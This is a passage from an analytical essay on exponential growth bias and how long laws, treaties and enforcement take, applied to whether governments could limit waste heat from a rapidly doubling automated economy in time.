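The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed". Teichman and Zamir summarise two of his objections: the numbers did not follow an exponential function, and air pollution need not grow exponentially. Apart from rounding, the series above is exponential, so the second objection is more serious here. A participant who expected pollution to level off might have had a good reason to give a low answer. Later experiments avoid this problem by telling people how fast the quantity doubles, and most people still guess too low.

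In 1979 Wagenaar and Han Timmers ran an experiment closer to the riddle. A computer screen showed a pond, ten centimetres on each side, filling with small squares of duckweed at an exponential rate. Participants watched and predicted when the weed would cover the pond. They expected it to take longer than it did. This error matters most for regulation, because people who make it think they have more time than they do.

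### Loans and infections

Debt grows exponentially when a lender charges interest on unpaid interest, so household finances offer a test of the bias outside the laboratory. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people to work out a loan's interest rate from its repayments. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year might think the rate is 20%, but it is about 35%, because the borrower owes less each month. Households that made larger errors borrowed more, saved less and benefited more from financial advice than otherwise similar households. These are correlations, but they suggest that the bias affects decisions people care about.

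Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Since their early guesses were too high, they had not simply missed the outbreak. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

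In the second experiment, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people forget how the spread speeds up. The warning partly corrected their estimates, and these participants supported social distancing more than the others did.

The third experiment used exactly five doublings. Participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then predicted the number 15 days later, which would be 32 times as large. Those who also estimated the number for every third day along the way gave final estimates 2.7 times as large as those who predicted only the final number. They were also more willing to support distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from estimating in steps.

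### Better ways to present growth

The wording of a forecast can matter even more. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or engineering, about an imaginary outbreak that would grow from 974 cases to about a million in 30 days. Some were told that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some then estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated the time until the millionth case.

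| What students were told | What they estimated | Share who underestimated growth | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 15,000 | about 1 million |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Grows 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 42% | 30 days | 30 days |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 21% | 30 days | 30 days |

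The best format in this experiment is also that of the lead time formula, which uses a doubling time to give the time until a threshold. An environmental agency that wants people to understand a growing pollutant should therefore publish the number of years left until the threshold as well as the latest reading.

Schonger and Sele found an even larger error when they asked about slowing the outbreak. Measures that lengthened the doubling time from three days to eight would have prevented about 985,000 cases. The median student's estimate was 8,600 when the question gave growth rates and 82,000 when it gave doubling times. Students asked how many days the measures would gain did far better, with median answers of 60 and 50 days against a true figure of 50. People who underestimate the benefit of slowing growth this badly will also undervalue a law that does so.

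Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) further analyzed the students who had estimated case numbers. They found that 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times expected the other students to guess too low, though most of the students who expected this had guessed too low themselves.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends counting doublings. If weekly cases have just risen from 500 to 1,000, they are only three more doublings away from 8,000, even though that number sounds distant.

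It also helps to present growth as a shrinking quantity. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a falling number of square miles per person. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students series that shrank exponentially, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and asked how the series would continue. The median student's answers reflected between 54% and 65% of the exponent, compared with about 20% for rising series, and the best quarter of the students answered correctly.

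More frequent data can make people worse at judging exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers found that people did better with the series 3, 20, 148 than with 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, which covers the same period. The jumps in the shorter series look more alarming. Monthly bulletins about a pollutant may therefore worry readers less than an annual one would, even though scientists need the monthly data.

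How well people judge exponential growth from a graph can depend on the graph's scale. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue the trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential curves. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), an experiment with 122 people, participants badly underestimated the later stages of an epidemic on ordinary graphs but came close to some of the correct values on logarithmic ones.

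Logarithmic graphs also cause mistakes. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that people misread the small marks on the logarithmic axis and sometimes overestimated growth. With an ordinary axis, about 90% could describe the graph correctly, but around 40% gave a wrong answer when comparing the future growth of two curves. A public report could print both versions, or state the doubling time in words.

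Some obvious remedies have failed. Teichman and Zamir describe one experiment in which prizes for accuracy made people spend longer on their estimates without improving them, and another in which raising the reward from $15 to $75 had no effect. People who used a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than people who were forbidden to. A calculator cannot correct a wrong method, and about a third of the participants in one study multiplied the growth rate by the number of years, as if growth never compounded.

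### Whether agencies make the same mistake

All these experiments tested individuals, mostly students and online volunteers. An environmental agency has trained staff and computer models, and a model with the right equation will compound growth correctly. Agencies will probably do better than these participants.

Experts probably judge exponential growth better than laypeople, though not perfectly. In April 2020, researchers asked both groups in Britain to predict the country's total number of COVID-19 cases by the end of the year. The median layperson predicted 250,000 and the median expert 4 million, while the outcome was about 6.4 million. The forecasters also had to guess what restrictions the government would impose, so this was not a pure test of how well people judge exponential growth.

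Models can change decisions as well as forecasts. In March 2020 the British government was inclined to wait, but it ordered a national lockdown after scientists at Imperial College London published a report modelling what would happen if COVID-19 spread unchecked. Teichman and Zamir use this case to argue for giving experts a larger formal role, like that of Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises the government on its five-year carbon budgets.

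Training reduces the bias but does not remove it. Advanced economics and business students who had taken relevant courses still underestimated growth, though by less than other students. Lammers and colleagues cite the 1975 study, whose participants included members of Pennsylvania's Joint Conservation Committee, as evidence that experience with growth processes does not eliminate the bias.

Officials may also fail to ask for a model when they need one. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019), people could pay for help with the arithmetic, but the amount they were willing to pay was barely related to how much the help would improve their answers.

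Even a good model depends on the growth rate its makers choose. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed annual installations of solar panels roughly levelling off, while actual installations kept rising fast. The agency's analysts assumed that growth would slow, as it usually does. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and sales of a new product level off once most customers own one. The same assumption would be dangerous in an automated economy, which could keep doubling for much longer than past experience would lead people to expect.

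Exponential growth is also hard to recognise early, when a few readings may fit a straight line equally well. Teichman and Zamir warn that treating every fast-growing phenomenon as an emergency would be too cautious. They advise monitoring it closely and improving the forecasts as data arrive. That is sensible if the quantity doubles every 25 years, but if it doubles every year, two more years of observation use up two of the five doublings.

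Finally, the people who run the models seldom make the decisions. Politicians depend on voters, so the voters' bias can delay a law even if every official understands the numbers. New York's mayor kept the schools open in March 2020 until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. In one simulation, starting social distancing a week earlier that month would have prevented about half of the US Covid deaths reported by 3 May. Teichman and Zamir concede that nobody can show how much of such delays the bias caused. Leaders also feared for the economy and might have hesitated even if they had fully understood exponential growth.

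Courts could be another obstacle. Teichman and Zamir worry that judges will strike down strict early measures as disproportionate because the harm still looks small. In the example with five annual doublings, a government that acted halfway through the lead time would have to defend a costly restriction in court while the pollutant was at 18% of its danger level.

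## How long laws and enforcement take

A government that accepts the evidence of a harm still has to write a rule or negotiate a treaty, and then make companies obey it. The response delay includes all of this work and runs from detection until the harmful growth has stopped. In past cases it has lasted from a few days to most of a century.

### From first warning to ban

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, wrote that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. A hundred years later, in 1998, the British government decided to ban white asbestos, and the European Union followed in 1999. The European Environment Agency (EEA) describes this case in the introduction to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), its first collection of such cases.

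The response to asbestos took a hundred years and involved several decisions. The diseases it causes usually appear decades after exposure. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931, well before researchers firmly linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955. But the industry was established long before regulation began. The EEA notes that manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products within 20 years of the first mines opening.

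Leaded petrol took almost as long. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that around 15 workers who made it died of lead poisoning in 1924, and that many experts warned at a one-day hearing in 1925 that it would harm the public. The same year, the American physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed (quoted in slides from the British climate research centre CCCEP, 2015). His prediction was correct, and the phase-out did not begin until the 1970s. Europe completed its phase-out in 2005. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria, the last of them, stopped in 2021.

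These cases probably overstate the usual delay. Most of the stories in the EEA's second volume (2013) are about harms that governments had wrongly dismissed, though five show the benefits of a quick response, according to the disaster-prevention website PreventionWeb. Counting from the first warning also makes governments look slower than they were, because few would ban a useful product on one inspector's report. But they often ignored much stronger evidence too, which the EEA calls "loud and late" warnings. Fear of overreacting is a weak excuse, because the agency found only four clear cases of needless regulation among the 88 alleged false alarms it reviewed.

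### Writing a rule

If a law already gives an agency the power to act, the agency can write a rule without waiting for the legislature. In the United States, it drafts the rule, sends it to the White House for review if the rule is important, publishes it for comment, revises it and issues the final version.

The consumer group Public Citizen measured how long rulemaking takes for "economically significant" rules, broadly those with an effect of at least $100 million a year, counting from when a rule first appeared on the government's regulatory agenda (results summarised in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, 2016). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found longer delays in two studies. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 important rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment, and *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012)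 covered Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standards.

| Rules | Average time | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically significant rules, all agencies | 2.5 years | not given | Legal Planet |
| Economically significant rules, Environmental Protection Agency | almost 4 years | not given | Legal Planet |
| 16 important rules issued in 2006–2008 | about 4 years | about 1 to nearly 14 years | GAO |
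| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | more than 7 years | 15 months to 19 years | GAO |

The 16 rules were not a representative sample, and most of the agencies kept little data on how long their work took. The figures also leave out the years before an agency takes up a problem and any lawsuits or grace periods that follow the final rule.

Workers can die from a known hazard while a rule to control it is unfinished. In 2006 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended an OSHA standard to prevent explosions of combustible dust. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. Iron dust killed five more in Tennessee in 2011. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee that more than a quarter of OSHA's standards had taken over ten years, and called it a national embarrassment that such explosions were still happening nearly six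 years after the recommendation. OSHA dropped the dust project in 2017.

Officials and outside experts told GAO that the delays came from growing procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict court review. Congress had set deadlines for 9 of the 58 standards that GAO examined, and OSHA finished those in half the time on average, according to *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, the law firm Littler's account of the hearing. Congress may have set deadlines for the easier cases, but the difference still suggests that priorities matter a great deal and that many rules spend years waiting for OSHA to work on them. Faster drafting, whether by AI or by more lawyers, would shorten only part of the process.

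Agencies can also issue rules faster by skipping public comments if they show "good cause", such as a natural disaster or an epidemic. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of major interim final rules, which agencies issue before taking comments.

OSHA can issue emergency standards too, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983, because it found the necessary evidence hard to assemble. In November 2021 it used the power to order large employers to require COVID-19 vaccination or regular testing, but the Supreme Court blocked the order about two months later.

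### A fast treaty and a slow one

If a pollutant harms the whole planet, one country's rules cannot stop factories elsewhere from releasing it, so controlling it usually requires a treaty. The most successful example is the Montreal Protocol.

In 1974, Molina and Rowland hypothesized that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the damage was still a prediction. International talks on the ozone layer began in 1982. In March 1985, two months before British scientists announced the ozone hole, the talks produced the Vienna Convention, which committed governments to research but not to cuts. Negotiations on cuts started in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while an American-led expedition was still flying through the ozone hole to find its cause.

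The protocol required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990, when they agreed to stop nearly all production by 2000, and again in 1992, when rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Even this success took 13 years from the hypothesis to the treaty, 22 years to the phase-out in rich countries and 36 years to the phase-out everywhere. Some factories later broke the ban on CFC-11.

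Waiting did less harm partly because the CFC industry stopped growing. Production of the two main CFCs fell when Americans gave up spray cans, and by the mid-1980s it had only returned to about its 1974 level. It also helped that a few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs. The largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

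The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters that belong to no country, went much more slowly.

| | Montreal Protocol | High Seas Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First UN talks | January 1982 | February 2006 |
| Formal negotiations on the text | 9 months | 4 years 9 months |
| Adoption to entry into force | 15 months | 2 years 7 months |
| First talks to entry into force | 7 years | almost 20 years |

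The High Seas Treaty covers several disputes at once, including who should profit from the genes of deep-sea organisms, and it affects fishing, shipping and mining. No small group of companies could settle these disputes by switching to a new product. The treaty took effect in January 2026, but its members still have to propose and approve each marine reserve.

An industrial boom would probably be closer to this case, or to climate change, than to CFCs, because almost every country would have a stake in the output. Countries at the UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so a few can block a text that most want. At COP31 in November 2026, they failed to agree on the main "cover" decision. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN's climate secretariat, still defends the process in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026). He writes that the world was once heading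 for well over 4°C of warming and now faces about 2.6°C if countries keep all their current pledges. That is a large improvement, but governments signed the first climate convention in 1992 and emissions are still rising.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws that govern it. For example, the main American law on industrial chemicals had no major revision between 1976 and 2016, while companies put thousands of new substances on the market.

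In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is difficult for governments to act early. While a technology is young, a government could change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, other industries have adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

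Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's examples of entrenchment. Once carmakers had designed engines for high-octane fuel and refineries had come to rely on lead to make it, removing the lead meant changing both the engines and the refineries. An automated economy could become entrenched in the same way if people came to depend on it for food and housing, as they do in Critch's production web scenario.

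Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies that they can still alter cheaply after they discover a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By this standard, a thousand small plants with short lives are safer than a few giant ones that have to run for 40 years to repay their cost.

The dilemma applies less to waste heat, land use and carbon dioxide, because governments already know enough about them to act early. The obstacle is getting governments to act. With an unfamiliar pollutant, governments would face the full dilemma.

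Laws that are proposed early can also be delayed. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

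If the new dates hold, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the original proposal. Postponing them took only eight months. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, and that ban began to apply in December 2026. The harm from these apps was easy to see, and they had few reputable defenders.

### Alerts without replies

The response to a leak can be slow even when detection is fast and repairs are cheap, as the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) shows. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has run MARS since 2023, using satellites to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, mostly from oil and gas sites. Software flags possible plumes in the images, analysts check them, and UNEP notifies the government and, in some cases, the company responsible.

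Satellite detection of methane leaks works well. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) describes an AI model that processed 25,024 satellite scenes in its first eleven months, which led to the verification of 2,851 leaks and to 834 notifications. Data from EMIT, a NASA instrument used by the UN's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), usually take between twelve hours and a week to reach analysts. In one case in *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026), NASA's own software found a very large leak three days after it occurred.

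Most methane alerts get no response. In late 2024 UNEP announced that only 1% had received one. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) reports that the rate rose to about 12% within a year. UNEP (2026) published the latest figure, 13%, in June. A response means that somebody investigated and reported back, but the site may still be leaking.

UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts by June 2026. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports that by November UNEP had confirmed repairs or other fixes at 46 major sources in 13 countries. Comparing these figures slightly understates the response, because one leak can set off many alerts, but the response is still poor when counted by leak. In its 2025 report, UNEP had recorded 25 cases of reduced emissions and had heard nothing about more than 900 sources.

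Turkmenistan's state gas company repaired a pipeline leak eight months after the first alert, although the work took no more than two days once it acted. UNEP sent that alert in October 2024. Satellites detected the leak again on 22 June 2025, and the company repaired it on 24 June.

Lack of equipment does not explain most of the unanswered methane alerts. Yemen's national oil company has no methane detectors, yet it investigates every alert and has temporarily shut down fields when repairs failed. Argentina's oil provinces also answer every alert. They own the oil and gas, so the companies have good reason to cooperate. Only ten countries respond to at least 80% of alerts, the rate UNEP wants to help countries reach by 2030, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026).

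The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* proposes that governments deal with the worst leaks within 30 days and the least urgent within 90, or at least have a repair plan by then. It also advises them to give officials clear legal authority to demand answers and repairs. MARS itself has no such authority, so a binding system with fines would probably do much better. But a company that fixes a leak can often sell the gas it saves, while one that had to stop building profitable factories would have far more reason to ignore a notification.

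### When governments act within days

Governments can move much faster than this in an emergency. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, just over three weeks after it reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia there. By early April, about half the world's population was under orders or advice to stay at home. Within weeks, governments had decided on restrictions and enforced them, factories had closed and most aircraft were on the ground. Carbon dioxide emissions fell sharply that spring as a result.

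Germany acted even faster after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011. Within four days, the government announced that the country's seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months. Courts later ruled the order for one plant unlawful because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing, but by then the plant had closed permanently.

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its two most advanced models, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. Anthropic was able to restore the models on 1 July.

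Visible harm, existing legal powers and the small number of parties to the decision made most of this speed possible. In 2020 people could see hospitals filling up. Britain based its first lockdown rules on a 1984 public health law, so ministers did not have to wait for a new one. Each country could lock down without any other country's consent. The Commerce Department also used existing powers, and it had to deal with only one company, which could switch off the models on its own servers.

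Visible harm may be the least essential of the three. The withdrawal order came so soon after the release that damage had little time to appear, so a government with strong powers and a single target can apparently act on fear of harm alone.

Measures imposed quickly are also easy to reverse. Anthropic's models were available again in less than three weeks, and most of the first lockdowns ended within months. People accepted the lockdowns partly because they expected them to be temporary. A permanent limit on industry would need support that lasted much longer, including through the years when it didn't seem to have prevented any harm.

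An automated economy would only partly meet these conditions. Governments already have the power to close a dangerous factory, and a single country could probably shut down much of its own industry within weeks if its government were frightened enough. But the harm would show up late, and a country that acted alone would lose output while its rivals kept growing.

### Permits slow growth before any harm appears

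Most industrial projects need a permit before construction starts, whether or not anyone has detected a new harm. Slow permitting therefore delays construction, whereas an existing industry keeps growing while officials write a new rule against it.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full environmental reviews of federal projects and permits took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Local opposition can delay projects further through lawsuits and planning disputes. Developers proposed SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it in 2023.

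If every new mine and power station had to wait that long, an automated economy could not double every year. This is a good reason to expect slower growth than Binder's calculations suggest, at least in countries that keep their present rules. Waits of a year or two would slow growth much less, as his figures for construction delays show.

Permits are a poor substitute for a limit on total growth. Officials usually judge one site at a time, so they can approve a thousand factories that are each acceptable but together cause too much harm. They also check mainly for harms they already know about. The same process also delays cleaner technology, including the SunZia transmission line, which carries wind power.

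Governments can cut permitting delays when they want growth badly enough. Tesla built its Shanghai factory quickly partly because local authorities rushed the permits through. In 2023 the US Congress set a two-year deadline for full environmental reviews, though agencies can extend it. A government that feared falling behind in an industrial race would be under pressure to go much further.

Local opposition may be harder to remove. A factory without workers offers a town few permanent jobs in return for the noise and lost land, so residents would have less reason to welcome it than they have to welcome a factory today. Its owners could pay residents, or build in a desert with few neighbours to object.

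## Adding up the delays at different growth rates

Institutions succeed if the lead time is longer than the response delay. The lead time shrinks as growth speeds up, but the response delay depends on scientists, governments and courts, which do not work faster just because factories multiply faster.

### A timetable for waste heat

Waste heat is a convenient example because scientists know roughly how much would be dangerous. People now release 0.037 watts of it per square metre, and 15 watts per square metre would eventually warm the Earth by 12°C. Suppose the world's total energy use doubles at regular intervals from today's level, and none of the new energy is solar.

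People who count power stations should notice by the time energy use has doubled, to 0.074 watts per square metre. That leaves 7.7 doublings before it reaches 15 watts per square metre (log₂(15/0.074)). People who measure only temperature notice when waste heat has warmed the planet by 0.2°C. The ocean delays this warming, so the faster waste heat grows, the higher it is by the time they notice. It has reached 0.3 watts per square metre if it doubles every 25 years, 0.7 if it doubles every two years, 1.2 if every year, and 11 if every month.

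The fast case assumes a response that takes two years, one to agree on the danger and one to stop the growth under emergency powers. Governments have never permanently restrained a worldwide industry that quickly. The slow case assumes eleven years, the time from the announcement of the ozone hole in 1985 to the rich countries' 1996 deadline for ending CFC production.

| Doubling time | Lead time, counting power stations | Lead time, thermometers only | Two-year response | Eleven-year response |
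|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 192 years | 142 years | in time | in time |
| 2 years | 15 years | 9 years | in time | in time only if people count power stations |
| 1 year | 7.7 years | 3.7 years | in time | too late |
| 1 month | 7.7 months | 2 weeks | too late | too late |

If people count power stations, an eleven-year response is fast enough as long as energy use takes more than about 17 months to double. If they wait for thermometers to show warming, the doubling time has to be more than about two years and five months. A two-year response is fast enough for doubling times down to about three months with counting and about eight months with thermometers.

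Eleven years is an optimistic estimate for a slow response. The response to climate change has already taken 34 years, and one that slow would be too late for any doubling time shorter than about four and a half years, even with counting.

Binder's estimates for an automated economy that uses current technology are mostly between one and two years. In that range, the outcome depends on whether governments respond as quickly as they did to CFCs or much faster.

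Even if the limit were 42 watts, the figure without climate feedbacks, people counting power stations would have about nine years with annual doubling, which is still less than eleven.

The ocean warms slowly, which allows some extra time for a shutdown after waste heat reaches 15 watts. The planet would take about two more years to warm by 12°C if industry doubled every year, and about three if it doubled every two years. Three years might be just enough for a shutdown to save people who relied on thermometers to detect the warming. Counting on this delay would be rash, because land warms faster than the sea and most factories would be on land.

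Other published timetables cover only the physical limit. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) estimates that waste heat could bring the Earth's surface to boiling point about 26 years after the invention of artificial superintelligence. He starts from 18 terawatts and ends at about 220,000, which is 13.6 doublings, or one every 1.9 years on average. At that pace, waste heat would pass 15 watts per square metre after about 17 years, so a government that planned around the boiling point would act about nine years too late.

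### Starting small

The table assumes that the world's whole energy supply grows at the new rate from the first day, but a real automated sector would begin as a small part of the economy. If people noticed it when it used 1% as much energy as the world uses today, its waste heat would have to double about 15 times to reach 15 watts. That would take about 15 years with annual doubling, long enough for even the eleven-year response, but only about 15 months with monthly doubling, which is too short for the two-year response.

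Early growth would also be slower. In the model in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, American energy production cannot double within two years of full automation, even if the economy reinvests everything it can spare. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, so anyone counting robots would see the growth.

Only people who track the new sector separately and are willing to restrict it while it is small gain the extra time. People who wait for the planet to warm would not notice the sector any sooner.

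### What each improvement is worth

The next table shows how much time various improvements would gain, starting from the 7.7 doublings available to people who count power stations.

| Improvement | Doubling every 25 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection ten times more sensitive (3.3 doublings) | 83 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| Danger level twice as high (1 doubling) | 25 years | 2 years | 1 year | 1 month |
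| Growth half as fast after detection | 192 years | 15 years | 7.7 years | 7.7 months |
| Response five years faster | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Passing a law faster makes little difference when energy use doubles every 25 years, because there is enough time either way. If energy use doubles every year, cutting the response time from eleven years to six means that regulation arrives in time instead of too late. If it doubles every month, six years is still far too long.

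Natural variation in the climate hides the signal however accurate the instruments are, so better thermometers would not provide the tenfold improvement in detection. Measuring something other than temperature can help more. If industry doubles every year, monitoring power stations instead brings detection forward by four doublings, or four years.

Slowing growth can give a late response enough time to work. Suppose energy use doubles every year and governments need eleven years to stop its growth, but after four years they manage to halve the growth rate. The 3.7 doublings left then take 7.3 years, which brings the total lead time to 11.3 years, just over the eleven needed. A temporary restriction could therefore help more than years of improvements in monitoring, even if it leaves the main dispute unresolved.

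The doubling time matters most because it multiplies the whole lead time. The response delay is next in importance, and it determines the outcome when the doubling time is a year or two. Errors in the detection level or the danger level matter less.

### When growth speeds up

Growth could speed up because robot technology improves, as Forethought expects, or because the economy shifts towards making machinery. In a version of Binder's model without construction delays, energy production doubles in 2.4 years, then in 1.4, then in 1.1.

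Suppose energy use doubles every two years at first, and the growth rate itself doubles after every three doublings, in line with the average learning curve for the whole economy. The first three doublings take six years, the next three take three years, and the three after that take six months each. Waste heat reaches 15 watts in 10.3 years, compared with 17.3 years if energy use kept doubling every two years.

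People counting power stations would notice after two years and have 8.3 years left. The eleven-year response, which was in time when growth was steady, would now be too late. People watching thermometers would notice after nearly eight years, when waste heat had reached about one watt, and have two and a half years left. Even if they correctly measured the current doubling time as one year, they would expect to have almost four years.

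Growth may not accelerate for long. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes faster-than-exponential growth that would become infinite at a definite date from faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite at every date. The first kind appears very hard to achieve once the model accounts for feedback that arrives in separate steps. If the percentage growth rate also has a maximum, growth settles into an ordinary exponential at that rate.

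Regulators can use this to calculate a worst case. If they know that energy use can never double in less than six months, 7.7 doublings must take at least 3.8 years. Unfortunately, estimates of the shortest possible doubling time range from months down to days.

### The argument in *The Limits to Growth*

The idea that growth and delay together cause disaster is at least half a century old. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used a computer model to study how population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another, often after a delay.

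In the model's "standard run", which assumes no major change in policy, industry grows until it has used up the best mineral deposits. Mining then takes so much capital that the rest of industry cannot replace its worn-out machines. Industry collapses, along with the farming that depends on it. Population keeps rising for a while and then falls. With twice the resources, industry grows for a few more years and pollution causes the collapse instead.

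Meadows and colleagues called this pattern overshoot and collapse and blamed the overshoot on delays. They compared the world to a car whose blindfolded driver relies on instructions from a passenger. The driver can manage at low speed, but at normal speed the instructions come too late.

Their best example was the insecticide DDT. They calculated that if the world began to reduce its use in 1970 and stopped completely in 2000, the amount in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995. They concluded that a society which controls pollution only after detecting harm will probably see the problem get much worse before it improves.

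They also tested a delay in policy. In one run, the world adopts birth control, recycling, pollution controls and limits on investment in 1975, and in another it adopts them in 2000. During the 25-year delay, the second world uses about as many resources as the first uses in 125 years.

The economist William Nordhaus, one of the book's main critics, objected in *Lethal Model 2* (1992) that the model had no continuing technological progress and allowed too little substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones. Its builders had also not estimated its equations statistically from data. Nordhaus wrote a much simpler model in which living standards decline for similar reasons, then added technological progress. Progress of 0.25% a year was enough to outweigh the drag from scarce land and resources, and rich countries had historically achieved 1–2%.

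Meadows, Randers and Meadows reply in *A Synopsis*, a summary of the book's 30-year update, that the model already includes some technical improvements and assumes that markets move capital almost without delay. Technology also costs money and uses energy, and it serves whatever goals a society has, including short-term profit.

Another reply comes from Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), written by a defender of the model. It recounts an earlier dispute in which Nordhaus compared real birth rates with an equation by Jay Forrester, who designed the prototype, and found a bad mismatch. Forrester answered that the equation was never meant to work alone, and showed that the complete model roughly reproduced the pattern in the data.

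Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the model to data. The refitted model still overshot and collapsed, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. The delay before pollution takes effect was among the parameters that changed most. Refitting addresses the complaint about data better than the complaint about technology, since new parameter values do not change which processes the model includes.

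Nordhaus seems right about minerals, for which people have often found substitutes. But he also describes a case that fits waste heat, in which pollution rises in fixed proportion to output and becomes catastrophic above some threshold. In that case, only technology that reduces pollution per unit of output can prevent disaster. He added that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic, but by the laws of physics, energy use produces heat in fixed proportion, and greater efficiency would only delay reaching the limit.

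The argument about delay also holds without the full model, because it depends only on growth, a limit and a late response. Meadows and colleagues list inattention, faulty data, wrong theories, deliberate deception and momentum as possible reasons for the delay.

### If everyone can see the boom

The strongest objection to this timetable is that nobody would need to detect an industrial boom. New factories would be in the news from the first day, so the delay would come from deciding what to do about them.

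For waste heat this is largely correct, and it is easy to add to the calculation. If people notice immediately, they have all 8.7 doublings from today's level to 15 watts, one more than in the table. With annual doubling, the lead time is 8.7 years and an eleven-year response is still too late. Perfect detection therefore does not save a slow government. (Nor does it help with an unfamiliar pollutant, as CFCs once were.)

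Nordhaus called this kind of failure a "political limit", meaning that a society could afford to prevent the damage but lacks the will or skill to do it. Competition makes such a failure more likely because, as Binder argues in Moorhouse's interview, it makes restraint on growth unstable.

Governments also might not start deciding as soon as they see the factories. They sometimes act early, as the American ban on CFC spray cans shows, so Meadows and colleagues overstated the problem when they wrote that political and social institutions almost never change in anticipation of a need. But an industry that made everyone richer would be harder to give up than spray cans were. If voters demanded to see warming before they accepted limits, the thermometer column would apply, even if everyone had known about the factories for years. With annual doubling, that would leave 3.7 years to act.

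## Bitcoin mining and AI data centers as test cases

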